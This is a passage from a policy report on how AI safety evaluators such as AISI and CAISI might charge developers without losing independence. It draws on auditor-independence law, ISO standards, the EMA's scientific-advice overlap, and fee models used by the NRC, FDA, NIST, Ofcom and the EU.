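In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and about $27 million for other services to it. Enron collapsed the following year after hiding its debts. In 2002 Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which bans accounting firms from providing certain other services to listed companies they audit (Section 201).

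Most of these services would leave the auditor checking its own work, such as when it keeps the company's books, designs its financial information systems, values its assets or runs its internal audit. Others, such as management functions, investment banking and legal services, would make the auditor part of the company's management or its advocate. For an AI evaluator, designing a developer's filter is like designing a financial system, and deciding whether a model is ready for release is like performing a management function.

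The law bans an auditor from providing these services and doesn't mention price, so an auditor that designed a client's accounting system for free would still break it. The firm can sell the same service to a company it doesn't audit.

Other services, such as tax advice, are legal if the company's audit committee approves them in advance and the company tells its investors. The committee consists of directors who take no consulting fees from the company. It can approve services late only if they cost no more than 5% of what the company pays the auditor that year and the company had not realised they fell outside the audit.

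This arrangement would not work well for AI. An audit committee acts for the shareholders, who rely on the audit, whereas the public relies on AISI's findings. An outside board or a parliamentary committee could better judge what AISI may offer a developer.

Separate rules deal with the auditor's financial motives. The SEC, the American markets regulator, issued *Strengthening the Commission's Requirements Regarding Auditor Independence* in 2003. Under these rules, an auditor is not independent if an audit partner is paid for selling other services to the client. The client must also disclose what it paid the auditor and for which services. The SEC's later amendments did not change the test for forbidden services, according to Grant Thornton's *SEC amends certain auditor independence requirements*.

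### Rules for certifiers and inspectors

ISO/IEC 17065, the international standard for organisations that certify products, is stricter than the American audit law. It bans a certifier from designing the products it certifies and from offering its clients consultancy on them, and the ban also covers any company the certifier controls. A related company outside its control may offer consultancy, but the certifier's managers and the people who decide on certificates may not take part in that work. An employee who has advised on a product must wait, often for two years, before reviewing it.

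The certifier can still explain its findings and clarify what the standard requires. In the filter example, it could report that the filter misses requests spread over ten messages, but it could not design a replacement.

ISO/IEC 17020, the standard for inspection bodies, is more flexible. Its 2012 edition defined three types of inspection body. Type A bodies had to be independent of anyone who designed, made, sold, used or maintained the items they inspected. Type B bodies were in-house units that worked only for their parent organisation. Type C bodies could serve outside customers even if they belonged to an organisation that designed or maintained such items, as long as the organisation kept the roles separate.

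The March 2026 edition of ISO 17020 replaced the three types of inspection body with Type A and "Type non-A", according to European Accreditation's *Publication of the new international standards*. *New ISO 17020 Standard Introduced* (2026), by the vehicle inspection association CITA, explains that every inspection body must be impartial, but only some have to be independent. An inspector with ties to the designer must therefore still judge fairly, and customers can find out about those ties.

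NATA's *ISO/IEC 17020:2026 Gap Analysis* (2026), from Australia's accreditation body, describes two rules that would suit an AI evaluator. Inspection bodies may not pay staff in a way that influences results, and they must keep looking for threats to their impartiality, including those arising from employees' relationships. An inspection body can also be Type A for some inspections and non-A for others. AISI could similarly state in each report whether it had advised on the model or its safeguards.

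These standards do not bind AISI, which does not certify models. But the EU's AI Act requires the notified bodies that assess high-risk systems to avoid consultancy that would conflict with their independence. For private auditors of advanced AI, *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends limits on non-audit services, disclosure of advisory ties, and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers. It also notes that many AI experts own shares in the companies they would audit.

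### Do advisory fees weaken audits?

The research on accountants is much less conclusive than the rules might suggest. Since 2001, American companies have had to disclose what they pay their auditors for audits and for other work, so researchers could check whether those that bought more advice from their auditors had worse accounts.

*The Relation between Auditors' Fees for Nonaudit Services and Earnings Management* (Frankel, Johnson and Nelson, 2002) found that companies that paid their auditors more for other services were more likely to just meet or slightly beat analysts' profit forecasts, which can mean that managers adjusted the figures. These companies also made larger discretionary accruals, which are accounting adjustments that depend heavily on managers' judgement.

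Ashbaugh, LaFond and Mayhew (2003) reexamined this evidence in *Do Nonaudit Services Compromise Auditor Independence?* The link with accruals depended on how researchers measured them, and it largely disappeared after adjusting for the companies' financial performance.

DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002) studied a decision that is more like deciding whether to issue an AI safety warning. An auditor that doubts whether a company can survive the next year should say so in its report, even though this may anger the client. In *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?*, they found that auditors of struggling companies were no less likely to issue this warning when they earned more from other services. They suggested that auditors' concern for their reputations and fear of lawsuits outweighed the fees.

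These studies mainly test whether income from advice makes an auditor lenient. They are weaker tests of self-review, because a large fee for tax advice may create less self-review than a small fee for designing an accounting system. *Auditor Independence, Non-Audit Services, and Restatements* (Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz, 2004) tests self-review more directly, by studying companies that later had to correct their accounts and separating fees by type of service. Fees for designing financial systems and for internal audit, which both create self-review, were not clearly linked to corrections. Companies that bought more tax services from their auditors made fewer corrections, perhaps because the auditors learned something useful from the tax work.

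This is evidence against the strictest view of advice. But the companies that chose to buy advice may have differed from the others in ways researchers could not see. Auditors also faced lawsuits and professional discipline, and had to apply detailed accounting rules. AI evaluators have fewer agreed standards, so an outsider would find it harder to show that a tester had judged her own design too leniently.

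### The European Medicines Agency

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) evaluates new medicines for the EU market and gets most of its income from fees. It also charges companies for scientific advice on how to design their clinical trials. Companies have received this advice for about two-thirds of the medicines that reach evaluation. In 2017 the European Ombudsman, who investigates the conduct of EU bodies, opened an inquiry into whether the advice could affect the later evaluations.

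The European Ombudsman's *Decision in strategic inquiry OI/7/2017/KR* (2019) describes how the jobs of advising companies and evaluating their medicines overlapped. A 24-member working party drafts the advice, and two of its members, called coordinators, lead the work. When a company later applies for approval, the agency's medicines committee appoints two of its own members, called rapporteurs, to lead the evaluation. About a fifth of the working party also sat on the committee, so the same expert could be both a coordinator and a rapporteur.

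In 2017 and 2018, one of the two rapporteurs had also been a coordinator for the same medicine in about 10% of evaluations. If two-thirds of the medicines had received advice, this overlap occurred in roughly 15% of the evaluations where it was possible. In one evaluation each year, both rapporteurs had been coordinators.

The EMA defended the arrangement. Mezher (2019), in *EMA to Implement Ombudsman's Recommendations on Avoiding Bias*, reported that the agency's director, Guido Rasi, had argued in 2017 that "no single person has the final say on a medicine's approval". The agency added that its advice was not binding on either side and that its own staff did not work on both the advice and the evaluation. It also said that experts in some fields were so scarce that banning them from doing both could harm public health.

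O'Reilly accepted that committees made the decisions, but replied that coordinators and rapporteurs write the drafts the committees discuss, so their views can shape the debate. She thought it natural for an expert who had recommended a trial design to be reluctant to criticise it later. She based her case on the risk of bias and the damage that even a suspicion of bias could do, and did not identify a medicine whose evaluation had gone wrong because of such bias.

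Most of the national authorities and companies she consulted thought the existing safeguards were adequate, while many academics and campaigners wanted change. Health Action International, which campaigns on access to medicines, called for a clear separation between advisers and assessors. The European Patients' Forum agreed with the principle but warned that complete separation was not always possible.

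O'Reilly asked the agency to separate the two jobs as far as possible, ensure that at least one of the two rapporteurs had not played a prominent part in the advice, and explain any exception publicly. She also asked it to publish a log of its contacts with the company, naming the experts involved. Rasi agreed to these steps in November 2019. None of them concerned the fee, and free advice from the same experts would have raised the same objection.

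The European Medicines Agency took more than five years to issue a written rule, which appears in its *Procedural advice on CHMP/CAT/PRAC rapporteur/co-rapporteur appointment principles, objective criteria and methodology* (2025). Under the rule, rapporteurs should not normally have been coordinators for the same product. The agency can make an exception for one of the two rapporteurs, but not both, if nobody else has comparable expertise. The rule does not mention the experts on the coordinators' teams, who may also have helped to shape the advice.

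AISI is large enough to copy this rule by appointing two lead testers, at least one of whom has never advised on the model. CAISI would find this much harder because it might have only one specialist in a subject.

### The Civil Aviation Authority's consultancy

The UK Civil Aviation Authority, which regulates aviation safety, puts some of its advisory work in a separate company it owns, CAA International. The company sells training and advice, drawing on the regulator's own specialists. Its customers include companies and foreign aviation regulators.

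The CAA's consulting work for foreign regulators creates little risk that it will have to review its own work, because it does not license them. A problem could still arise if the CAA had to judge whether a foreign airline was safe to fly to Britain and relied partly on checks by a regulator that its consultants had trained. Work for British companies is riskier, because they may later need the CAA's approval.

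Selling advice through a separate company keeps the money and contracts apart, but that achieves little if the same specialists work for both organisations or if customers think buying advice will help them get approval. ISO/IEC 17065 bars certifiers from offering consultancy, including through companies they control.

The prime minister has already offered AISI's expertise to other countries. AISI could charge foreign governments for training their testers without later having to judge a product it had helped to make, and this income would not depend on the developers it examines.

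### Why evaluators should still give feedback

Advice can prevent harm that a later test would only detect. The EMA argues that its advice keeps patients out of badly designed trials, which could expose them to risk without producing useful evidence. It also cites an analysis in which 15% of the developers that followed its advice failed to get approval, compared with 25% of all developers.

The 25% includes developers who followed the advice, so the gap between them and the others is larger than it looks. If half of all developers followed it, the failure rate among the others would be 35%. The advice may have improved the trials, but well-run companies may also have been more likely to follow it, and assessors may have been more lenient toward trials that they or their colleagues had recommended. The figures are consistent with all three explanations, so they are weak evidence that the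 advice made medicines safer.

The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes outside evaluators as both an independent check on companies' claims and a "constructive partner" to developers. If the institute's testers find a way around a safeguard against biological weapons, they should tell the developer, since no other company can fix it. Developers would also have less reason to provide access if they got no feedback in return.

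Feedback can still make a later test misleading. Suppose AISI has 100 attacks on a filter and 40 succeed. It gives the developer 50 of the attacks, chosen at random, and keeps the rest secret. After the developer repairs the filter, only 1 of the 50 shared attacks works, but 15 of the secret ones still do. A retest with only the shared attacks would show a failure rate of 2%, although the rate for the secret attacks is 30%.

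AISI recognises part of this problem, since it wants to tell developers enough to fix their models without revealing its full testing method. It also writes its methods and draft reports before it receives a model, which makes it harder to adjust the test later to suit a safeguard that staff like. However, it does not settle the final attack prompts beforehand, so testers still have some discretion, which self-review could bias.

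### Which advice can an evaluator safely give?

Advising causes self-review even when the advice is free. The engineer would still be testing in July the filter she had recommended in March. A fee adds a reason to give more advice, and to give it to the customers who pay most. It could also make an evaluator too harsh at first and too lenient later, because a serious warning creates demand for a repair and a good result afterward makes the repair look worth buying. California's garages had a similar reason to fail cars that they could then be paid to fix.

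| Advice | Risk of self-review | What should happen before the same body tests the model | Should it charge? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining a test method | Very low | Every developer gets the same information | It could sell training at a published price |
| Saying what to supply for a test | Low | The body keeps a record of what it said | Only as part of the price of the test |
| Reporting a weakness | Low | The body keeps some attacks secret for the retest | Only as part of the price of the test |
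| Recommending a particular repair | Moderate | Somebody else leads the retest, and the report discloses the advice | No, because it would profit from finding faults |
| Designing a safeguard or deciding whether to release a model | High | A different organisation does the test | No, and it should not do this work free either |

A developer can hire a private company to design its safeguards, and AISI can then test them without having helped to make them. But sometimes only AISI will have information about a weakness. If AISI sold that information separately from the test, a developer that refused to pay could release a model with a dangerous flaw that the government already knew how to exploit.

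## How do public technical bodies set their fees?

The British and American governments generally tell their agencies to charge what a service costs to provide, but agencies bill for that cost in several ways. Some charge by the hour or set a fixed price. Others combine a fee for each application with an annual fee, or divide their costs among all the companies they supervise. The method determines which companies pay, and it can reward an agency for working slowly, finishing early or taking on more work.

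### What counts as the full cost

British departments follow HM Treasury's *Managing Public Money*, the government's handbook on handling taxpayers' money. Its standard approach is to set fees that recover the full cost of a service. According to *Written evidence submitted by Mr. Hleb Buziuk (GFC0004)*, a submission to a parliamentary committee, the full cost includes overheads, depreciation (the value that equipment loses each year) and the cost of capital, as well as wages. The cost of capital is a charge for money tied up in assets, which the government could have used for something else. The Scottish Government, which has similar rules, normally sets this charge at 3.5%.

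A hypothetical evaluation body buys computers for £20 million and expects them to last five years. Depreciation adds £4 million to its yearly costs, and the cost of capital adds £700,000 in the first year, although the body receives no invoice for either. If it left these costs out of its fees, taxpayers would pay for part of every test.

The Scottish rules let ministers use public money to subsidise a service for some or all users, and charges for information services are usually low or waived. Services that compete with private firms normally charge a commercial rate. AISI's voluntary tests could belong in this group, since private evaluators do similar work.

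The Treasury also lets departments balance costs and income over time. HM Treasury's *DAO 0526 service level costing*, a letter from June 2026, told departments to recover the full cost over a defined period, or the share they had agreed at the last spending review. This would suit an AI evaluator, because several developers might release models in the same month and none in the next. A department that wants a new fee must also state on HM Treasury's *Fees and Charges Template* whether the money would replace the charging body's existing grant or add to it. For AISI, the answer would determine whether fees paid for more testing or just saved the Treasury money.

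*Circular No. A-25*, from the White House Office of Management and Budget, requires American agencies to charge identifiable recipients for special benefits, such as a passport or a pilot's certificate. A benefit is special if it goes beyond what the general public or the rest of the industry receives. Agencies charge the full cost if the government provides the service in its role as sovereign, and the market price otherwise. Agencies that want an exception must ask the budget office's director.

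The Office of Management and Budget defines full cost as the direct and indirect costs to any part of the federal government. If a National Laboratory helped CAISI with a test, the fee would have to include the laboratory's costs. A market price would be harder to find, because it requires an open market and few private evaluators do comparable work.

The rule on special benefits also limits what a developer should pay for. A company that asks CAISI to test its safeguards gets a benefit its competitors don't. But a study of how far Chinese developers are behind American ones gives the company no special benefit, so the circular would not support charging it for the study.

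British departments often fail to recover the full cost in practice. The National Audit Office's *Financial management of fees and charges* (2025) reviewed seven services and found that only four had met their cost-recovery targets in 2023–24. Services meant to recover their full costs recovered 88% on average, and six of them fell a combined £340 million short. Departments took an average of 63 weeks to change a fee. AI developers release new models every few months, so a testing fee that took this long to change could be several models out of date.

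### Charging by the hour

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses and inspects nuclear plants, charges companies for the hours its staff spend on their applications and inspections. It recalculates the rate every year. The calculation for the 2026 financial year is in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026):

hourly rate = (direct salaries + programme support + agency support) ÷ (direct staff × productive hours per person)

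= ($361.3 million + $115.3 million + $312.3 million) ÷ (1,582.1 × 1,481)

= $788.9 million ÷ 2,343,090 hours

= $337 an hour

Direct staff are those who work on the commission's main tasks, such as reviewing licences. Their productive hours exclude holidays, sick leave, training and general administration, so they total only 1,481 a year. The commission generally bills separately for the cost of outside contractors who do this work.

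Direct salaries and benefits account for $154 of the $337. The other $183 pays for support staff, management and the rest of the organisation, so the rate rises when fewer direct staff share these overheads. It rose from $318 the year before, mainly because the commission expected to have about 121 fewer direct staff, while agency support cost almost the same.

This effect would be larger at a small evaluation body. If the body had $1.5 million of overheads and ten testers who each worked 1,500 chargeable hours, it would have to add $100 to its hourly rate to cover the overheads. If two of the testers left for jobs in industry, it would have to add $125, and developers would pay more for the same work.

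A 2024 law gave developers of advanced reactors a reduced rate that covers only the direct salaries and benefits of the reactor safety programme. In 2026 the rate is $154 an hour ($282.8 million divided by 1,831,405 hours). Taxpayers cover the difference, for which the commission set aside $19.4 million. Governments could subsidise AI testing for universities or small companies in the same way, by charging them for testers' time but not for overheads.

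A body that charges by the hour can normally earn more by taking longer over a review. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has less to gain from this because it must recover about 100% of its budget through fees each year, apart from certain excluded activities. For 2026, it had to recover $818.8 million. It expected to raise $188.2 million of that, or 23%, from service fees, which include the hourly charges, and the rest from annual fees, including about $5.55 million from each of the 95 operating power reactors. When it bills fewer hours, the annual fees rise to make up the difference.

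In 2026, the commission expected less income from hourly fees because its staff had become much faster at reviewing applications to renew reactor licences. The companies that applied benefited, but the drop was one reason the annual fee for every reactor went up. An AI evaluation body that charged by the hour and had no annual fee would lose income when it worked faster.

An hourly charge would reward an AI evaluation body for running longer tests. That isn't entirely bad, since longer tests can reveal abilities that short ones miss, but the charge would also give the developer more reason to keep the test short.

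The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 2026 rule sets fixed caps on service fees for requested work that ends in a final safety evaluation, as President Trump had ordered. The commission expects the caps to give applicants more certainty about their costs. Once a review reaches its cap, the commission can't charge that applicant for further hours. An AI evaluation could reach a similar cap when testers have found something strange and need more time to understand it.

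### Fixed prices

NIST, CAISI's parent agency, charges fixed prices for validating cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that encrypts data. An accredited private laboratory tests the module and sends a report to NIST, which reviews it and decides whether to validate the module. NIST's *Information on CST Lab Accreditation and Fees* (2016) explains that the laboratory and NIST charge separately for their work.

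In October 2018, NIST charged $8,000 for a full validation at the lowest of its four security levels and $10,000 at the others, according to atsec's *FIPS newsletter* (2018). Some lighter reviews cost $2,000 or $4,000. NIST could also charge an extended fee, which was $3,000 or $4,000 for a full validation. These amounts are old, but NIST still had both a base fee and an extended fee in 2026. The extended fee applies when a review takes extra time because the module is complex or the report is poor. NIST doesn't validate a module until it has collected all the fees (NIST, 2026).

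A body can set a fixed price by multiplying its hourly rate by the average time a job takes. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission does this for some licences to use radioactive materials. It estimates the average hours from five years of records and reviews that estimate every two years. At $337 an hour, a licence that takes 30 hours on average would cost $10,110, which the commission would round to $10,100.

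Fixed prices reward speed because the body receives the same amount whether the job takes 20 hours or 40. They also reward volume if the body can use the saved time to take on more paying customers. This may be what the public wants for a routine review with a clear end. It is riskier for AI evaluations because testers can almost always try one more attack, and a fixed price gives them a financial reason to stop.

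NIST's extended fee reduces this problem because reviewers can charge more for a difficult report. It also gives laboratories a reason to submit clear reports. But someone has to decide which reports warrant the higher fee, and a body that needs money could classify more of them as difficult.

Charging everyone the average cost creates another problem when customers can refuse to buy. Suppose half of all AI models take 1,000 hours to test and half take 2,500, and an evaluator charges every developer for 1,750. Developers of the simpler models pay 75% more than their tests cost. If they stop coming, the evaluator is left with the difficult models and does 750 hours of unpaid work on each one until it raises the price. A body with a statutory monopoly over compulsory tests could ignore this, but AISI and CAISI depend on developers who volunteer their models for testing.

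### Application and annual fees

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews new medicines and gets part of its budget from the companies that make them. It starts with a revenue target and calculates the fees needed to meet it. According to RAPS's *FDA unveils FY 2027 user fee rates*, the base for the 2027 target was $1,515,410,160, before adjustments for inflation and other factors.

Companies pay in two ways. As FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Rates for Fiscal Year 2026* explains, there are fees for certain applications and yearly programme fees for certain approved products. The law requires 20% of the target to come from applications and 80% from the programme fees:

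application fee = 20% of the target ÷ expected number of full application fees

programme fee = 80% of the target ÷ expected number of programme fees

For 2027, the FDA charges $4,600,753 for an application that needs clinical data and half that for one that does not. The programme fee is $416,857 per product. At these prices, raising the FDA's unadjusted base of $1.515 billion would take about 66 full application fees and 2,900 programme fees, with each half-price application counted as half a fee. The real numbers will differ somewhat because the agency adjusted the target.

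The number of companies paying affects fees as much as the target does. The FDA divides the target among applications, so more applications can lower the fee. The base for 2027 was almost 6% higher than in 2026, yet the application fee fell by 1.7% and the programme fee by 5.7%. Lachman Consultants' *PDUFA User Fees Announced for 2027* (2026) suggested that the decrease might reflect staff cuts at the agency or a recent recovery in applications.

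It uses the average number of fee-paying applications over ten years, so one unusual year doesn't change the fee much. An AI evaluation body could not copy this part of the method, because even the oldest are only about three years old. The number of models they tested in their first year is a weak basis for estimating how many they might test in 2027. If a body set its fee expecting ten evaluations but only eight developers came, it would collect 20% less than planned.

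The FDA gains, at least within a year, when more companies apply than it expected, because it then collects more than its target from application fees. Companies owe the fee whether or not the agency approves the medicine. They pay programme fees each year for approved products, so approving one medicine can bring in up to five fees a year for its different strengths, worth about $2.1 million in total. The target limits this gain because the agency later divides roughly the same sum among more products. The fee structure alone doesn't establish whether fees have affected the FDA's decisions.

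### Levies on online platforms

In the 2026/27 financial year, Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, began charging companies a levy for its work on online safety. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology said in its *Guidance to the regulator about fees relating to the Online Safety Act* that fees from industry would make the regulation "cost neutral to the exchequer".

Ofcom divides its costs by the combined revenue of the companies that have to pay, and charges them all the resulting percentage:

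a company's fee = its qualifying worldwide revenue × (Ofcom's online safety costs ÷ all payers' qualifying worldwide revenue)

Qualifying revenue comes from the parts of a service that the online safety law covers. A company pays a fee if it earns at least £250 million of this revenue worldwide, a threshold the minister agreed in November 2025 (Kendall, 2025, in *Implementation of the Online Safety Act*). Companies that earn less than £10 million of it from British users are exempt (Ofcom, *Online safety fees*). If Ofcom collects too much or too little, it accounts for the difference in the following year's fees.

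Ofcom told companies to plan for a fee of about 0.02% to 0.03% of their qualifying revenue, according to Digital Watch's *Ofcom closes initial online safety fees notification window*. Ofcom could confirm the exact rate only after companies had reported their revenue. At the planning rate, a company with £10 billion in revenue would owe £2 million to £3 million, and one at the £250 million threshold would owe £50,000 to £75,000.

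The EU's Digital Services Act bases fees on the number of users instead of revenue. Under the Act, the European Commission itself supervises the largest online platforms and search engines. It divides its estimated costs by the number of services it supervises, then adjusts each share for the service's number of monthly users in the EU and for how much of the year it was on the list of supervised services. No company may pay more than 0.05% of its worldwide net income from the previous year, according to the European Parliament's summary of the rules.

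The European Commission charged €54.8 million in fees in 2025 to pay for its work in 2026, according to its *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026). It had 24 services on its list at the end of 2025, so the average was about €2.3 million per service. Every company paid by the deadline.

The Commission has to estimate its costs a year ahead, and it can be wrong by a lot. It expected to spend €58.2 million in 2025 but spent only €42.6 million, partly because it hired staff later than planned. It will take the €15.7 million surplus into account when it estimates its costs for 2027. Companies eventually benefit from the surplus, but the Commission holds their money in the meantime. A new AI evaluation body would probably make similar errors, because it would also have to guess how quickly it could hire scarce experts.

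The profit cap creates a larger problem because a company that made a loss pays nothing, even if it has hundreds of millions of users. PYMNTS's *EU Court Tells Commission to Redraft Digital Services Act Fee Rules* (2025) reported that Meta complained about this. Meta estimated that it would owe €11 million for 2024, according to Brussels Signal's *Meta and TikTok defeat European Commission in court on DSA fees* (2025).

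The Commission added ChatGPT to its list as a very large search engine in August 2026 (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). If OpenAI had no net income in the relevant year, the cap would reduce its fee to zero. The fee pays for supervising large online services, not for testing AI models. But if a government based an AI levy on profit, some of the largest developers might owe nothing. Ofcom's method avoids this because it uses revenue.

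### The Meta and TikTok rulings

Meta and TikTok challenged their first supervisory fees, which the Commission had set in 2023. On 10 September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the fee decisions on procedural grounds (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Digital Services Act*, 2025). The Commission had set out its method for counting monthly users in each company's fee decision. The court held that the method was an essential part of the calculation, so it belonged in a delegated act, a general rule that the European Parliament and member states can block.

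The court found nothing wrong with the obligation to pay. It kept the annulled decisions in effect temporarily, so the companies got no immediate refund. It gave the Commission up to 12 months to adopt the method properly. Brussels Signal reported that this period starts when the judgments become final. The Commission said it needed to make only a formal correction.

The Commission nevertheless appealed the Meta ruling on 20 November 2025 (Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission filed appeal against General Court judgment concerning Digital Services Act*). By March 2026 both rulings were under appeal, and the Commission faced eleven court cases over its fees, including challenges from Google, Amazon and the German clothes retailer Zalando. If the 12 months start only when the judgments become final, the appeals have delayed the deadline.

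Companies that cannot avoid a levy by refusing a service may still dispute how the levy is calculated. Legislators who want an AI levy could reduce this risk by defining the calculation in the law. They would have to decide, for example, whether a cloud company's revenue from renting out computers counts as AI revenue, and how to count people who use a model through someone else's app. If they left these choices to the evaluation body, it could end up in court against the developers whose models it was testing.

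Levies do not reward long hours, speed or volume, because the total stays the same however the body spends its time. But they also put little pressure on the body to be efficient. A developer can refuse to buy a £500,000 test it thinks is poor value, but it cannot refuse to pay a levy. Legislators or ministers therefore have to control the body's costs.

### An illustrative price for one AI evaluation

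AISI's budget can show how much these methods would charge. The figures that follow are illustrative, because AISI has published no price for an evaluation. It has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. Suppose exactly 100 of them each did 1,500 hours of chargeable work a year, close to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1,481. The hourly rate would be:

£66,000,000 ÷ (100 × 1,500) = £440

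If eight testers worked on one model for six 37-hour weeks, they would spend 1,776 hours on it. At £440 an hour, the developer would owe about £781,000, not counting any extra computing.

An evaluator could bill separately for computing, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission does for contractors. Based on the earlier estimates for AISI's cyber tasks, this could add between about $7,800 and almost $1 million to the fee, depending on how long the tasks were.

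The £440 rate is probably too high, because it is based on AISI's full £66 million, which also supports research, work on open-weight models and advice to ministers. If £20 million of that had nothing to do with paid tests, dividing the other £46 million by the same 150,000 hours would give about £307 an hour, and the evaluation would cost about £545,000. At the £440 rate, the developer in the first calculation would have paid about £237,000 more than that, towards work it had not ordered.

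The overcharge gets much worse if the body divides its whole budget by only the hours it can sell. If developers bought 60,000 of the 150,000 hours, a rate of £440 would raise £26.4 million. To raise the full £66 million, AISI would have to charge £1,100 an hour, and the same evaluation would cost nearly £2 million. Some developers would probably stop buying tests, leaving even fewer hours to spread the cost over.

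A body can avoid this by charging only for the share of its staff, computers and overheads that goes to paid tests. The resulting fee may be much lower. The think tank IFP puts the full cost of one technical employee at CAISI at $350,000 a year, which is about $233 an hour if the employee works 1,500 hours a year. At that rate, 1,776 hours would cost about $414,000.

The next table applies all four methods to the full £66 million, so it shows the most that developers could be asked to pay. It uses invented figures of 20 paid evaluations a year, 40 models on sale, and £100 billion in combined revenue for the developers that pay. For the hourly and fixed prices, it also assumes that AISI could fill all its staff's chargeable hours with paid work of some kind.

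| Method | Calculation | Illustrative bill | What brings in more money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly rate | £440 × hours worked | £781,440 for 1,776 hours, plus computing | Longer tests |
| Fixed price | £440 × an average of 1,776 hours | £781,440, however long the test takes | More tests, each finished sooner |
| Application and annual fees, with the FDA's split | 20% of £66 million ÷ 20 evaluations, and 80% ÷ 40 models | £660,000 per evaluation and £1.32 million a year per model | More evaluations than expected, or more models on sale |
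| Levy on revenue | £66 million ÷ £100 billion | 0.066% of revenue, or £13.2 million for a developer with £20 billion | Only a larger approved budget |

Under the levy, a developer with £500 million in revenue would pay £330,000, less than half the price of one evaluation at the hourly rate. The largest developers would pay many times more than under an hourly rate. A levy also makes it easier to justify charging companies for the body's whole budget, including research on the industry's risks, because that research concerns all the companies that pay. The buyer of a single test has no particular reason to fund such research.

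The rate of 0.066% is more than twice the rate that Ofcom told online companies to expect. On £100 billion of revenue, Ofcom's rate would raise £20 million to £30 million. If the developers' combined revenue doubled, AISI's rate would fall to 0.033%, and they would pay the same total. But because the levy is on worldwide revenue, developers would owe 0.33% of that revenue if five governments each charged 0.066% for their own evaluation bodies, and much of the money might pay for five teams to run similar tests on the same models.

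## What has reliance on fees done to medicines regulators?

Medicines regulators take money from the companies whose products they judge, so people often cite them when discussing whether to charge AI developers. The American regulator, the FDA, has charged fees for more than thirty years, and researchers can compare its decisions with what later happened to patients. Drug reviews became much faster after the fees began. Researchers still disagree about whether faster reviews made approved medicines more dangerous, and the effect of the money is hard to separate from that of the deadlines that came with it.

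### Fees in return for deadlines

By the late 1980s, a typical new drug took more than 12 years from the laboratory to approval, and the FDA's review took 2.6 of those years. Grabowski and Wang, in *Do Faster FDA Drug Reviews Adversely Affect Patient Safety?*, describe a common explanation for such delays, which is that officials who approve a harmful drug damage their reputations, but few people notice the patients who suffer while a good drug waits. AIDS activists drew attention to those patients in the 1980s, and the FDA responded with faster routes for drugs against life-threatening diseases.

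Congress then tried to speed up the review of all new drugs. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, a company paid a fee when it applied to sell a new drug, and the FDA used the money only to review new drugs. In return, the FDA agreed to act on 90% of applications by a deadline. It had six months for priority drugs, which promise a significant advance on existing treatments, and 12 months (later ten) for the rest. The fee for a full application was $573,500 in 2004, about an eighth of the 2027 fee.

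The FDA promised only to make a decision by the deadline. It could approve the drug, turn it down, or tell the company to fix certain problems first. But if it missed too many deadlines, it risked losing tens of millions of dollars in fees that paid for its staff, as Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) point out in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*.

Average review times fell from 24.2 months in 1992 to 14.2 months in 2002. A study that Grabowski and Wang cite attributed about two-thirds of the fall to the Act and the rest to a trend that had already begun. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Comments on FDA's PDUFA VIII Reauthorization Process* (2026), the median approval time is now 12 months for standard drugs and eight for priority ones. Americans used to wait for drugs already approved elsewhere, but about 70% of new medicines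 now get their first approval in the United States. The Chamber, a business lobby, attributes these changes entirely to the Act, which probably overstates its effect.

### How the FDA and industry renew the deal

Congress renews the Act every five years. The current version expires on 30 September 2027, and the FDA will need a new law to keep collecting the fees after that (FDA, *PDUFA VIII*). Before each renewal, the FDA negotiates with the drug industry over the fees and the "performance goals", such as review times, that come with them (Holland & Knight, 2026). The FDA sets out the agreed goals in a commitment letter, and Congress makes the final decision.

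Orelli (2026) reported in *BIO 2026* that the latest agreement took 127 negotiating sessions. Patient and consumer groups met separately with the FDA. Minutes from the FDA (2026) show that the seventh of these meetings, in May 2026, was a half-hour video call to confirm that the talks with industry had finished.

The FDA published the proposed letter for 2028 to 2032 on 14 August 2026, with comments due by 16 October. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026) lists a discretionary, one-time extension of a review's deadline among the letter's changes. The Chamber supports new meetings where companies and the FDA could resolve manufacturing problems before they delay an approval.

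Companies can also use the talks to resist policies they dislike. According to BioCentury's *Industry shifts FDA from punitive to reward-based America First PDUFA policy* (2026), one proposal would have charged companies $10 million for running the first human trials of a drug outside the United States. By April, the negotiators had replaced this with a $2 million discount for companies that ran those trials in the country.

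### How much of the money comes from industry

The FDA's income from industry fees grew from about $29 million in 1993 to $884 million in 2016, according to The BMJ's *Are drug regulators sufficiently independent from the companies they regulate?*. The European Medicines Agency got 20% of its funding from industry in 1995 and 89% in 2022.

The journalist Maryanne Demasi compared six regulators for The BMJ. These are the figures from Demasi (2022):

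| Regulator | Share of budget from industry | Total annual budget | Routinely receives data on individual patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 96% | AU$170 million | No |
| European Medicines Agency | 89% | €386 million | No |
| United Kingdom | 86% | £159 million | No |
| Japan | 85% | ¥29.1 billion | Yes |
| United States (FDA) | 65% | $6.1 billion | Yes |
| Canada | 50.5% | C$2.7 billion | No |

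The $6.1 billion is the budget of the whole FDA, which also regulates food and many other products. The French drug bulletin Prescrire gives the same 65% as the share for regulating human medicines only, so multiplying the two numbers would greatly overstate what drug companies pay. The share for medicines has risen. Fees paid for about half of the FDA's spending on new drug reviews in 2008, and for more than 60% of drug-review spending in 2014, according to Worst Pills, Best Pills (2014).

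A more recent but weaker source gives a lower figure for the British regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA). According to a critical letter quoted in Naked Capitalism's *UK Medicines Regulator MHRA's Role As Pharma "Enabler" During Pandemic* (2024), the agency got 50% of its funding from fees for services, 25% from regular charges on industry and 25% from the government. The total from fees and charges, 75%, could differ from Demasi's 86% because the funding changed or because it was counted differently.

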